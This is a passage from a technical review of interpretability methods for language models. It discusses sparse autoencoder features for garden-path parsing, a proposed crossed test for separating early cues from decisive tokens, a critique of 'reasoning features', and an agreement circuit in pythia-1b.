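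The probe assigned the highest probability to the object link for NP/Z prompts and to no link for NP/S prompts. In both cases, the other reading still had moderate probability at every layer except the last, where the probe worked poorly.

The probes and the circuits share many features. Hanna and Mueller used attribution patching to find the features that most influenced the probes' output. In layers 3 and 4, these included 35% to 45% of the circuit's features, whereas a random choice would have included almost none.

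### Features that fire before the verb

Hanna and Mueller report that "many influential features" were active early, and they take this as a warning that a model can do well on syntactic tests for unexpected reasons. All of the features fire before "was", so "many" makes sense only if the remark refers to tokens before the ambiguity begins. In the NP/Z example, those tokens are "After", "the" and "politician".

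Hanna and Mueller don't count or name these features. The most likely candidates are word detectors such as 0/8234, which fires on "the". Many detectors for words that occur in only one sentence failed to reach the threshold, so the detectors in the circuit are probably mostly for words that many of the sentences share. Hanna and Mueller assembled the condensed NP/Z diagram by hand, and one of its groups has the label "'the' in subordinate clauses", which would fit the first "the" in the example.

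If the early features are word detectors, the remark is no reason to doubt the labels of the grammatical features. A detector for "the" should fire at "the", so it isn't firing too early. An object detector that fired at "politician" would be a problem, but Hanna and Mueller don't identify one.

The zero baseline also helps explain why early word detectors score so highly. Setting the feature for "the" to zero removes some of the information that the word was there, which can disturb the prediction even if the word has nothing to do with the choice between the readings.

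Hanna and Mueller mention that the baseline $a'$ could instead come from another sentence. If it came from the version with "arrived", every feature before the verb would score exactly zero, because a causal model has the same states at "After the politician" in both versions. These early features do affect the output, and some of that effect may reflect a legitimate expectation, since "After" makes a later comma likely. But their activations are the same in both versions, so those activations can't by themselves explain why the model responds differently to "signed" and "arrived".

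### Questions after the full sentence

Hanna and Mueller gave the models the disambiguating word in only one experiment. They presented complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" and then asked "Did the boy smile?" or "Did the boy feed the chicken?". Pythia often gave the same answer whatever the question, so its accuracy was 50%. Gemma answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly.

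Hanna and Mueller wanted to test what happens to the model's early analysis when a later word rules it out. They distinguish two possibilities. In *repair*, the model keeps using features it computed earlier for particular readings, such as subject and object detectors, and selects among them. In *reanalysis*, it reuses only neutral features, such as word detectors, and may compute new ones for the correct reading.

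They built new circuits for Gemma, this time scoring features by their effect on the probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". The new circuits' overlap with the old ones was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. Many of the strongest features simply promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of the "Yes" features fired on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma did not repair its earlier analysis, and they found no sign that it built a new syntactic one.

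They also removed ten features at a time and asked the questions again. Removing the NP/Z features that favour the correct reading left accuracy on the NP/Z questions at 70.9%. The largest change came from removing the features found with MV/RR sentences that favour the correct reading, which lowered accuracy on the NP/Z questions to 60.4%. Each of the 24 sentences has two questions, so the two results differ by five answers out of 48.

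The scores measure each feature's effect on Gemma's answers to questions. A feature could respond strongly to "smiled" and still have little effect on whether the model outputs "Yes" several words later. The experiment therefore doesn't establish what happens at the disambiguating verb, which later patching studies examine more directly.

### The missing comparison across verbs

The versions with "rejected" and "arrived" are well suited to testing the features because they have the same length, "bill" is in the same position, and the verb settles the parse before "bill" appears. But Hanna and Mueller report feature scores and activations only for the ambiguous prompts. They use the other versions to compare next-token probabilities and to check the probes.

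The model computes next-token probabilities from its state at "bill", so the next-token results show that this state depends on the verb. They don't show which features account for the difference. The difference could come from the subject and object detectors, or from any of the hundreds of features that the circuits leave out.

The probes mostly gave the expected answers. The object link was more probable than no link after verbs that require an object, and less probable after verbs that rule one out. The probes had trouble with the NP/Z sentences containing verbs like "arrived", and they usually still gave some probability to the impossible reading. More importantly, each probe also receives the state at the verb, so it could predict from "arrived" alone that no object follows, even if the state at "bill" were identical.

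The missing measurement is how active a feature such as 4/8505 is at "bill" after each of the three verbs. If the feature were just as active after "arrived" as after "rejected", "object noun" would be the wrong label, and something like "noun after a verb" would fit better. If it were active only after "rejected", it would be responding to the verb that settles the parse.

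## Crossing an early cue with the decisive token: a test of one feature

Comparing feature 4/8505 across the three verbs would show whether it responds to a verb that settles the parse. But in most garden-path sentences, the verb is only an early cue, and a later word is decisive. A feature that depends on the verb and one that depends on the later word will usually agree, because most sentences turn out the way the verb suggests. To tell them apart, we need sentences where the verb suggests one reading and the later word requires the other.

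This test combines existing methods in a new way, and the activations in the worked examples are invented.

### Two verbs and two continuations

This crossed design comes from psycholinguistics. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, applied it to language models' surprisal. One of their 32 items begins "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off". Other versions replace "scratched" with "struggled", which cannot take an object, or add a comma after the verb. In all four models they tested, "took off" had higher surprisal without the comma. If a model uses information about whether the verb can take an object, adding the comma should reduce surprisal less after "struggled" than after "scratched". This difference was clear only in the two models trained on large amounts of text.

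"Struggled" settles the parse by itself, so it can't serve as an early cue. A test of a feature needs two verbs that both leave the decision open, one that usually takes an object and one that can but usually doesn't. The continuation then settles the decision:

| Verb | Sentence | "The deer" is |
|---|---|---|
| hunted | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods | object |
| hunted | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | subject |
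| raced | While the man raced the deer it ran into the woods | object |
| raced | While the man raced the deer ran into the woods | subject |

The sentences with "hunted" are the pair from Ding, who uses them to study how a garden path affects later text.

"Ran" is decisive because it can only be a past tense (the participle is "run"). "It" still allows one unlikely completion, "While the man hunted the deer it startled ran", where "the deer it startled" is the subject of "ran" and "it" might be a drone. One can either exclude relative clauses without "that" and state the exclusion, or measure at the final full stop, where the ambiguity is gone.

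Corpus counts help in choosing verbs. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) estimated from Wikipedia how often each of its verbs takes an object. The share ranged from 0.102 for "sail" to 0.775 for "explore". These two would make a good second item, since "the bay" can be the object of either, as in "While the crew explored the bay it froze".

The noun should be about equally plausible as the object of both verbs, or the early cue will come partly from the noun. Plausibility had a large effect in Amouyal and colleagues' experiment on people. After the garden-path sentence about the deer, they asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" and counted "yes" as wrong. Replacing "the deer" with an implausible object such as "the child" improved accuracy more than reordering the clauses to remove the garden path did. The verb's object rate had at most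 a weak correlation with accuracy (0.19 or less). But that isn't strong evidence that readers ignore the rate, because someone who parsed the sentence correctly could still reasonably guess that a man hunting near a deer was hunting it.

### Separating the two effects

Let $a_{h,\text{it}}$ be the feature's activation in the sentence with "hunted" and "it", and name the other three in the same way, with $r$ for "raced". The effect of the decisive token is the average difference between the continuations, and the effect of the early cue is the average difference between the verbs:

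$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{h,\text{it}} - a_{h,\text{ran}}) + (a_{r,\text{it}} - a_{r,\text{ran}})\big]$$

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{h,\text{it}} - a_{r,\text{it}}) + (a_{h,\text{ran}} - a_{r,\text{ran}})\big]$$

Suppose someone has labelled each of these three invented features "object reading":

| Invented feature | hunted, it | hunted, ran | raced, it | raced, ran | $D$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
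| Follows the reading | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| Follows the verb | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Needs both | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

For the feature that follows the reading, the continuation makes a difference of 1.8 after "hunted" and 1.7 after "raced", an average of 1.75, while the verb makes a difference of only 0.2 or 0.1. The pattern is reversed for the feature that follows the verb, which stays at 1.9 after "hunted the deer ran" even though "the deer" is now a subject.

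All three features have an activation of 2.0 in the sentence with "hunted" and "it". Someone who looked only at ordinary sentences, where verbs like "hunted" usually have objects, might give all three the same label.

The feature that needs both has a sizeable $D$ but hardly responds to an object after "raced", so the averages alone don't describe it. Its two continuation effects differ by $1.9 - 0.1 = 1.8$, compared with 0.1 for the feature that follows the reading and zero for the one that follows the verb. A study should therefore report all four activations as well as $D$ and $E$.

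The measurement has to come at the first word of the continuation or later. At "deer", $D$ must be zero in a causal model, so a value larger than rounding error points to a mistake in the code.

The label also affects where to measure. A feature that tracks the current reading should still be active after the noun. But Hanna and Mueller take 4/8505 to be a detector of object nouns, which should fire on "deer". Such a detector would not be expected to fire on "ran" under either reading, so a small $D$ there would not count against it. Testing it requires a decisive token before the noun. One can measure at "deer" in "While the man hunted, the deer", with and without the comma, and then repeat the comparison with "raced" in place of "hunted".

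### How a word detector passes, and what stops it

A feature that fires at 2.0 on the word "it" and nowhere else would have activations of 2.0, 0, 2.0 and 0 at the first word of the continuation, so $D$ would be 2.0 and $E$ would be zero. This result is better than the one for the invented feature that follows the reading.

Using several words for each continuation helps identify the detector. "The deer" can also remain the object in "the deer they ran" and "the deer the dogs ran", while "fell" and "froze" can replace "ran" in the version that rules out the object reading. Averaged over the three object continuations, the detector's $D$ drops only to 0.67, which could still be mistaken for a good score. The individual word pairs are more informative because $D$ is zero for every pair without "it".

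Swaps that keep the reading show the same thing more directly. Changing "it" to "they" leaves "the deer" as the object but takes the detector from 2.0 to zero. In the other reading, "fled" is the natural replacement for "ran", but it can also be a participle ("the deer fled by the rest of the herd"), so "froze" is safer. If a feature follows the reading, these swaps should change its activation much less than a change of reading does.

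A detector for pronouns in general would still fire if "they" replaced "it", but not if "the dogs" did. It would also fire in "While the man hunted, the deer it startled ran", where the comma has already made "the deer" a subject.

A single word pair can mislead, as the surprisals published in *Darkness Visible* (2026) show. The paper has 15 pairs of sentences in which one verb cannot take an object and the other can. GPT-2's surprisal at the marked word should be higher after the verb that can. In one pair, it is 5.4 after "struggled" and 11.6 after "scratched". But in three of the first seven pairs, surprisal is lower after the verb that can take an object. In one of these, it is 13.2 after "slept" and 11.3 after "ignored". The marked words in those three pairs are "standing", "in" and "sitting", each of which can begin a description of the noun and leave the object reading open, as in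 "woke the mother in the next room". So the exceptions may come from marking the wrong word rather than from how GPT-2 processes verbs.

Token counts need attention as well. "It ran" is one word longer than "ran", so every later word has a different position in the two sentences, and a feature that is sensitive to position could produce a difference. An adverb solves this:

- While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods.
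- While the man hunted the deer quickly ran into the woods.

The object reading is still possible after "quickly", since the man could have hunted the deer quickly, but "ran" then rules it out. If each word is one token, the two sentences differ only at token 7, and token 8 is "ran" in both. A detector for "it" doesn't activate at token 8 in either sentence. A feature that responds to the preceding word could still pass this test, so the adverb should vary too.

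All the sentences deliberately omit a comma that a careful writer would include. If only the object version had one ("the deer, it ran"), a feature that just detects commas would have a large $D$. The missing commas make the sentences slightly odd, but under both readings.

The last problem is the number of features. Each of Pythia's autoencoders has 32,768, so about 328 could pass a test with a significance threshold of 0.01 by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of features (the Bonferroni correction) lowers it to $3 \times 10^{-7}$. If the test just counts how many of 24 items go in the expected direction, a feature passes only if all 24 do, because 23 out of 24 gives a p-value of $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

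A more practical method is to divide the items into two sets with different verbs, nouns and continuations. The first set is used to choose, say, ten candidate features, and the second is held out to test them. The corrected threshold for ten features is 0.001, which a result of 21 out of 24 items would meet. The held-out set also gives a fairer estimate of $D$, because the feature with the largest $D$ on one set of sentences will usually have a smaller $D$ on another.

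### Removing the feature before and after the decisive token

A feature can pass all of this without the model using it. To check whether the model does, one has to change the feature and measure the output. Write $\mathbf{d}_i$ for the $i$-th column of the autoencoder's matrix $W_d$, the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction. Changing the feature's activation from $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$ to $f'$ changes the model's state to

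$$\mathbf{x}_t' = \mathbf{x}_t + \big(f' - f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Setting $f'$ to zero removes the feature, and setting it to the feature's value in another sentence patches it. Both leave the rest of the state unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

In the test before the decisive token, the feature is changed at "deer", and the output is how much more likely the model makes "it" than "ran" as the next word. Removing an object feature should lower that preference. But removing a feature that tracks the verb could also lower it, because an object is likely after "hunted". So this measurement shows that the feature affects the prediction, but not whether it is an object feature or a verb feature.

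A patch at "deer" has to take its value from the sentence with the other verb, because the two continuations have the same states at that word.

After the decisive token, the test must measure an output that still depends on the reading, such as the answer to a question. "Did the man hunt the deer?" is a poor choice because, as Amouyal and colleagues note, the accurate answer is "not necessarily". They point out that verbs like "wash" avoid this problem. In "While the boy washed the dog barked", the boy washed himself, so the answer to "Did the boy wash the dog?" is no. In "While the boy washed the dog it barked", the answer is yes.

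For a feature that follows the reading, one would expect these results at "barked" and later words:

- With "it barked", removing the feature makes "yes" less likely.
- With "barked" alone, the feature is nearly silent, so removing it changes little.
- With "barked" alone, turning the feature on makes "yes" more likely.

A feature that tracks the verb would still be active in the sentence with "barked" alone. If removing the feature there made "yes" less likely, it would be representing a reading that the sentence has ruled out. If removing it had no effect, the model would no longer be using it.

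Removing a feature at "dog" also affects the states at "barked", because the model computes them partly from the state at "dog". To measure the noun's direct effect on later words, one has to keep the original states at "barked" and let the altered state at "dog" affect only the words after "barked".

The control features for this step should be about as active as the tested feature and affect the output about as much, rather than being chosen at random.

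### Is early firing a fault?

One could defend the feature that tracks the verb by arguing that it represents "an object is likely". The verb is evidence of whether an object will follow, so it would be reasonable for the feature to fire before the decisive token.

That is a good defence of early firing. The crossed test does not penalise early firing, because it measures $D$ and $E$ after the continuation has settled the decision. Two further checks determine whether the defence applies to a particular feature.

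One is whether the cue predicts the reading in ordinary text. The verb's overall object rate isn't the right number here, because by the time the model reaches the noun it also knows that a noun phrase follows without a comma. Suppose that the object comes right after the verb in nine of ten uses that have one, and that in one of a hundred uses without an object, some other noun phrase follows directly with no comma. With the Wikipedia rate for "sail", the probability that the noun phrase is an object is

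$$\frac{0.102 \times 0.9}{0.102 \times 0.9 + 0.898 \times 0.01} = 0.91 .$$

For "explore" it is 0.997. Under these assumptions, the probability of an object differs greatly between the two verbs before the noun, but only slightly at the noun. A feature whose activation was proportional to that probability would be almost as active on "the bay" after "sailed" as after "explored". A feature with an activation of 2.0 after one verb and 0.3 after the other would be responding to something else about the verbs.

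An activation need not be proportional to a probability, though. If it followed the log odds, the values for the two verbs would be in a ratio of about 5.7 to 2.3. A better test therefore uses many verbs and checks whether the feature's activation at the noun rises with the share of noun phrases in that position that are objects, as counted for each verb in a large corpus. If it does, the early firing reflects a reasonable expectation that the noun is an object. If the activation varies widely among verbs with the same share, the feature is picking up a spurious cue.

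The other check is whether the feature stops influencing the answers once the decisive token contradicts it. Expecting an object doesn't help after "the deer ran", so if removing the feature at that point still changes the answers, "an object is likely" doesn't adequately describe what the feature does.

This check can go wrong when the model has misread the sentence. In the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues, people answered only 37% of the questions about the misreading correctly, and the best language model tested, o1-preview, averaged 78%. If a model still treats "the dog" as the object of "washed", an object feature that stays active accurately reflects the model's parse, even though that parse is wrong. A fair test uses items on which the model's answers show that it has switched to the subject reading.

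### Inserting cue words: the case of "reasoning features"

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to "reasoning features". Several earlier studies had identified these as features that are more active in step-by-step solutions than in other text. But such solutions also contain many phrases like "First, I need to", so this method would also select a feature that fires on those phrases. Inserting the phrases into text without any reasoning presents the cue without the property it usually accompanies, as "hunted the deer ran" does in the crossed test.

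For each model and layer, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of worked reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each 64 tokens long. They recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage and kept the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. Then they took a few words, usually three, on which each feature was most active and inserted them into ordinary passages. They measured the change with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and called 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

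| Models | Features with at least a small effect | Features with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | 43–56% | 1–8% |

The ranges cover different layers and two reasoning datasets. The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% comes from the first two rows. Across all 22 configurations, which include two other ways of ranking features, the range is 43% to 96%. The two models in the last row are exceptions because few of their features responded strongly to the inserted words. One of them, Gemma-2-2b, is the larger model in Hanna and Mueller's study.

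Ma and colleagues tried eight ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by whichever had the largest effect. With 500 passages per condition, this probably produces few false positives. A feature that didn't respond at all would reach $d = 0.2$ by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so the chance of it doing so in at least one of eight tries is less than 1%.

A more serious gap is that the comparison passages had no insertions. Inserting any three words disrupts a passage, and some of the weaker effects may come from that disruption. Inserting three unrelated words would have been a useful control, much like the swaps that keep the reading. The size of the effect also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. In the 12B model at layer 22, on a dataset of mathematics problems, mean activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. The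 median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

They also offer a reason to expect this result from sparse autoencoders. Suppose a model's state during reasoning is the sum of a cue of size $a$ along one direction and a varying part of size $b$ spread evenly over $m$ other directions. An autoencoder's penalty on activations, with strength $\lambda$, shrinks the cue to $a - \lambda/2$. Of the varying part's squared size, it keeps on average at most a fraction

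$$\frac{2\,\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $m = 100$, three quarters of the cue survives, but no more than 1.4% of the rest does. Each of the hundred directions carries too little to be worth the penalty.

Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified model, not a description of how autoencoders train. The argument also depends on the property being spread over many directions. That is plausible for reasoning, which can take many forms, but a parse decision has only two answers and might need only a few directions. The argument therefore gives less reason to doubt syntactic features.

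For the features that did not respond to inserted words, they used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It generated a hypothesis about what each feature detects, then wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not activate it. None of the 248 features they tested this way in the main experiments counted as a genuine reasoning feature. One of them responded to "to" in phrases of purpose or necessity and activated strongly on "To bake the perfect chocolate cake, I need to preheat the oven".

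Some of the counterexamples are weaker than that one. For a feature that fires on openings such as "I need to consider", one paraphrase reads "Surrounding information allows AI systems to interpret user intent correctly". This contains no reasoning, so a real reasoning feature shouldn't fire on it either. "I need to figure out which tire looks low" counts as text without reasoning, which is debatable. Gemini also made the final classification, so its criteria for reasoning affected both the examples and the results. A syntactic test has an advantage here because grammar determines whether "the deer" is an object in each sentence.

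Choosing features on one dataset and testing them on another would also have changed the candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, the 100 features selected with mathematics problems and the 100 selected with general questions had between 11 and 32 in common.

Influence on the output also failed to identify reasoning features. When Ma and colleagues amplified the top three features in the 12B model, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but a fall to 13.6% is large. A feature can therefore strongly affect the output without representing the property in its label.

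Since no feature passed the full procedure, the results don't show whether any feature could. To check this, one can train a probe on the model's states at "ran" to distinguish the two readings, then run its output through the crossed test as if it were a feature. If the probe does well on held-out verbs and continuations but no single feature does, the model's states at that position contain the information, but the autoencoder hasn't isolated it in one feature. If the probe fails too, the sentences or the readout position may be the problem, and a low $D$ is weak evidence about any feature's label.

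## Changing the subject's number in agreement sentences

In "The keys to the cabinet", the word "keys" settles the verb's number well before the verb appears. An experimenter can change only "keys" to "key" and measure a feature at "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. This makes the crossed test easier to run on agreement than on garden paths, although the subject noun settles the verb's number only under a certain condition.

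### When the noun settles the verb

A singular subject noun settles the verb's number only if the verb comes next, since "The key to the cabinet" could continue with "and the lock", which would make the verb plural. The same is true of a plural noun like "keys", because "The keys' owner" takes a singular verb. So for agreement, we call the verb's number *conditionally certain* after a word if the verb can come next and, when it does, only one number is grammatical.

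| Words so far | Number of the verb, if it comes next |
|---|---|
| The | no verb can come next |
| The key | singular |
| The key to the cabinet | singular |
| The key and the lock | plural |
| These | plural |
| The sheep | singular or plural |

"These" shows that the subject is plural even without a noun, as in "These are", so in "These keys" the number is certain one word before the noun. "The sheep" can be singular or plural, so the number is uncertain until the verb. In "The sheep slept" it remains uncertain, because most English verbs show number only in the present tense.

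Unlike strict certainty, conditional certainty can change before the sentence ends. "The key" takes a singular verb, but extending it to "The key and the lock" makes the verb plural. A claim that the subject noun is decisive therefore applies only to one particular prompt. The usual agreement test builds in the condition by comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are". If a model also gives "and" a high probability after "cabinet", less probability is left for the two verbs, but their ratio need not change.

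### Three edits

The definition suggests three edits to "The key to the cabinet":

- **Subject noun:** changing "key" to "keys" should change the verb from "is" to "are".
- **Distractor noun:** changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" should leave the verb as it is. (The distractor is the noun that other studies call an attractor.)
- **Determiner:** changing "The" to "This" should also leave the verb as it is, but the evidence for a singular verb now comes one word earlier.

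Few English determiners suit the third edit. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) notes that only demonstratives, such as "this" and "these", change form to agree with the noun. Words like "each" and "several" also indicate number, but swapping one for the other changes more of the meaning.

The determiner edit is most useful with a noun like "sheep", whose singular and plural forms are the same. "This sheep near the fence" and "These sheep near the fence" differ only in the first word. A feature that responds to plural endings would activate equally at "sheep" in both. If a feature activates at "sheep" only in the second, it must be responding to the number marked on "These".

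The first two edits work best together. The formulas from the crossed test apply here, with the subject's number as the decisive evidence and the distractor's number as the misleading cue. The table shows where three invented features would fire if we measured them at the last noun.

| Prompt | Verb | Plural subject | Plural noun at this token | Any plural noun so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | silent | silent | silent |
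| The keys to the cabinet | are | fires | silent | fires |
| The key to the cabinets | is | silent | fires | fires |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | fires | fires | fires |

The subject edit can distinguish a plural-subject feature from one that responds to any plural noun so far in the sentence, but only if the distractor is plural. The second feature then fires whether the subject is singular or plural, so the edit changes only the first.

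A study should report results for singular and plural distractors separately, since they may not be equally difficult. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) summarises experiments in which people make more agreement errors with plural distractors than with singular ones. People also make fewer errors with a possessive such as "elves'" than with an ordinary plural such as "gardens".

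### An agreement circuit in pythia-1b

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, change the subject's number to find the parts of a model that carry it. They study pythia-1b, a causal model with 16 layers and a billion parameters, and ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m. Their main prompts come in pairs like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They compare "is", "was" and "has" with "are", "were" and "have" as the next word.

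In each pair, call one sentence the base $b$ and the other the source $s$, with correct verbs $\ell_b$ and $\ell_s$. The *agreement gap* is the average log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities:

$$G^b = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\ell_b \mid b)}{p(\ell_s \mid b)}\right], \qquad G^s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\ell_b \mid s)}{p(\ell_s \mid s)}\right].$$

For a model that gets agreement right, $G^b$ is positive and $G^s$ is negative. Let $C$ be some part of the model. To measure its *necessity*, Yao and colleagues replace its activations with their average over many sentences, which removes the information about this subject. To measure its *sufficiency*, they run the base sentence with $C$'s activations from the source sentence:

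$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}.$$

A necessity of 100% means that the model's preference between the verbs disappears. A sufficiency of 100% means that changing $C$ alone has the same effect as changing the subject noun.

The models learned agreement early in training. Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in both sentences, as Hu and colleagues did in their agreement suites. Through step 512 of 143,000, every model scored below 2% because it gave singular verbs the higher probability whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000, median accuracy for the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and pythia-1b scored 99.0%.

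Accuracy then fell slightly, to a median of 91.7% for the smaller models and 94.8% for pythia-1b, which went from two wrong pairs out of 192 to ten. Yao and colleagues report that the errors at the end of training involve distractors that differ in number from the subject, and they suspect that the distractor misleads the model. Each pair contains exactly one such sentence, since the subject changes and the distractor doesn't. If the distractor had no influence, about half the errors should have been in the other sentences.

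The parts responsible for agreement kept changing after the models had learned it. In pythia-1b, reaching 50% on both necessity and sufficiency took about 555 neurons at the subject noun at step 2,000, but only about 31 by the end of training. The attention head that contributed most to moving the subject's number to the final position also changed, from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13 (counting from zero).

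The final circuit has 18 neurons and that one attention head in layer 13:

1. Ten neurons at the subject noun, in layers 1 to 12, are strongly active on plural nouns.
2. The attention head carries the number from earlier positions to the last noun.
3. Eight neurons at the last noun, in layers 14 and 15, raise or lower the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduces the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Patching in the source activations changes the gap to −2.29. The source sentence's own gap is −3.48, so the sufficiency is $(3.48 + 2.29)/(3.48 + 3.48) = 83\%$. Patching all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises sufficiency only to 88%.

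Five of the eight neurons at the last noun reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. Averaging out all five increases the agreement gap by 24.7%. A search that kept only helpful neurons would have missed them and given a misleading picture of how the model reaches its prediction.

The circuit is only part of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues left out layer 0, where replacing the activations at the subject damaged predictions much more than replacing them in a later layer did. They suggest that layer 0 may construct the number that the circuit then carries. They also chose some neurons by hand from several rankings and removed three that made little difference, so someone else could reasonably end up with a slightly different list.

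### Does the circuit work in other sentences?

Yao and colleagues found the circuit with prepositional phrases, then tested it on other constructions and on 80 sentences from Wikipedia.

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
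| No distractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

It also worked with new subject nouns (82% sufficiency) and 36 new verb pairs (85%). Sufficiency was only 42% when an adverb came last, as in "The guard near the doctors often", although the model itself still preferred the correct verb by a wide margin. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only when the verb follows a noun phrase. They would have missed this limit if they had always measured at a noun.

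One item in the Wikipedia set shows the problem with "and". Its singular subject is "The method and timing of mowing", with "is" as the correct verb, and its plural subject is "The methods and timing of mowing", with "are". Many writers would use "are" in both, so changing "method" to "methods" doesn't reliably change which verb is correct. One item in 80 hardly affects the average, but it is a reason to check automatically collected sentences by hand.

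### Which edits the study includes

All of these pairs use the subject edit. In the prepositional-phrase sentences, the distractor is singular in some pairs and plural in others, but never changes within a pair. The two kinds of relative clause have only singular distractors, and the determiner before the subject is always "The".

Testing with both singular and plural distractors rules out the possibility that the circuit sends the last position only information about whether any plural noun has appeared. If it did, patching in the other subject's number would change nothing when the distractor was plural, so the average sufficiency could be only about 50%, but it was 83%. The relative clauses don't provide the same check, because a feature for any plural noun would pass this test with singular distractors.

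Changing only the distractor would show how far it shifts the preference between the verbs, even where the model still chooses correctly, and whether the plural-noun neurons respond to a plural distractor. Yao and colleagues measured what these neurons respond to by placing one word at a time after "The". One neuron averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, and about −0.10 on both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. That supports calling it a plural detector, but it doesn't show that the neuron distinguishes subjects from other nouns. The attention head may select the subject instead.

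Without the determiner edit, we also can't tell whether the neurons activate only on plural noun forms. "These sheep" would test this. If the neurons didn't activate at "sheep" and the model still predicted "are", the model would have used something other than their activity at the noun to determine the subject's number.

### Tracing number from the subject to the verb

Yao and colleagues adapted their sentences from *CausalGym*, a 2024 benchmark that turns SyntaxGym items into pairs for patching. In the original agreement items, the distractor always has the opposite number from the subject, as in "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senator". Both nouns differ between the two sentences, so a patch could carry the number of either. *CausalGym* changes only the subject and aligns the sentences region by region, so that a patch at "near" in one uses the state at "near"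 in the other.

A patch in *CausalGym* changes the state along a single direction $\mathbf{a}$, scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{x}_b' = \mathbf{x}_b + \big((\mathbf{x}_s - \mathbf{x}_b) \cdot \mathbf{a}\big)\,\mathbf{a}.$$

The patch's score is the change it causes in the log ratio of the two verbs' probabilities. The average score over pairs is the numerator in the formula for sufficiency. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the information has a causal effect.

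For agreement sentences, the two ends of the map are predictable. Before the first layer, the sentences differ only at the subject noun, so only a patch there can have an effect. After the last layer, only the state at the final position affects the prediction of the next word. Patching the layers in between shows how information about number moves from the noun to the final position.

*CausalGym* examines two other constructions. One uses the sentence "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where "no" makes "any" a possible next word. In pythia-1b, the effect of the negation appears at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in the later ones.

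Yao and colleagues ran a similar test for agreement, patching the attention head's input from one position at a time and measuring how far the verb preference moved. By the end of training, the sufficiency was 0.38 for the subject noun, 0.18 for the preposition and almost zero for the determiners. Some of the number information therefore passes through the preposition, which the 18-neuron circuit omits. The result for the first "The" had to be zero because its state in a causal model is the same in both sentences, so it is not evidence that the head would ignore "These".

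### Controls with arbitrary labels

A direction can have a large effect because the search for it was too flexible. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) trains the direction $\mathbf{a}$ to make the patched model predict the other sentence's verb. To check how much this training contributes to its success, *CausalGym* replaces the two correct next words with "dog" and "give" and trains again. No grammatical mechanism connects the subject's number to those words, so a method that does well on them is doing more than finding an existing feature. *Selectivity* is the score on the real task minus the score on this control.

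On pythia-1b, DAS averaged 10.74 across the benchmark's 29 tasks, compared with 3.66 for the direction that a linear probe learned. But its selectivity was lower (3.34 compared with 4.24), so its higher score came mostly from its ability to fit whatever labels it received.

"Give" is a poor control word for number, though, because it is itself a plural verb form. It fits after "The guards near the manager" but not after "The guard near the manager". In a model with 31 million parameters, the probe's score for agreement across a prepositional phrase was 3.28 and its selectivity was 4.80. Selectivity can exceed the score only if the control score is below zero somewhere. That could happen if the control paired "give" with singular subjects, because a direction that really encodes number would then push the model the wrong way. Two nouns or two adverbs would be better control labels.

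Yao and colleagues also used DAS to look for a single direction inside their attention head. Patching only that direction, one of the head's 256 dimensions, gave a sufficiency of 71%, slightly more than the 68% from patching the whole head. DAS trains for this effect, so the 71% alone is weak evidence. Patching the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect, which is more convincing.

### Forcing attention onto the distractor

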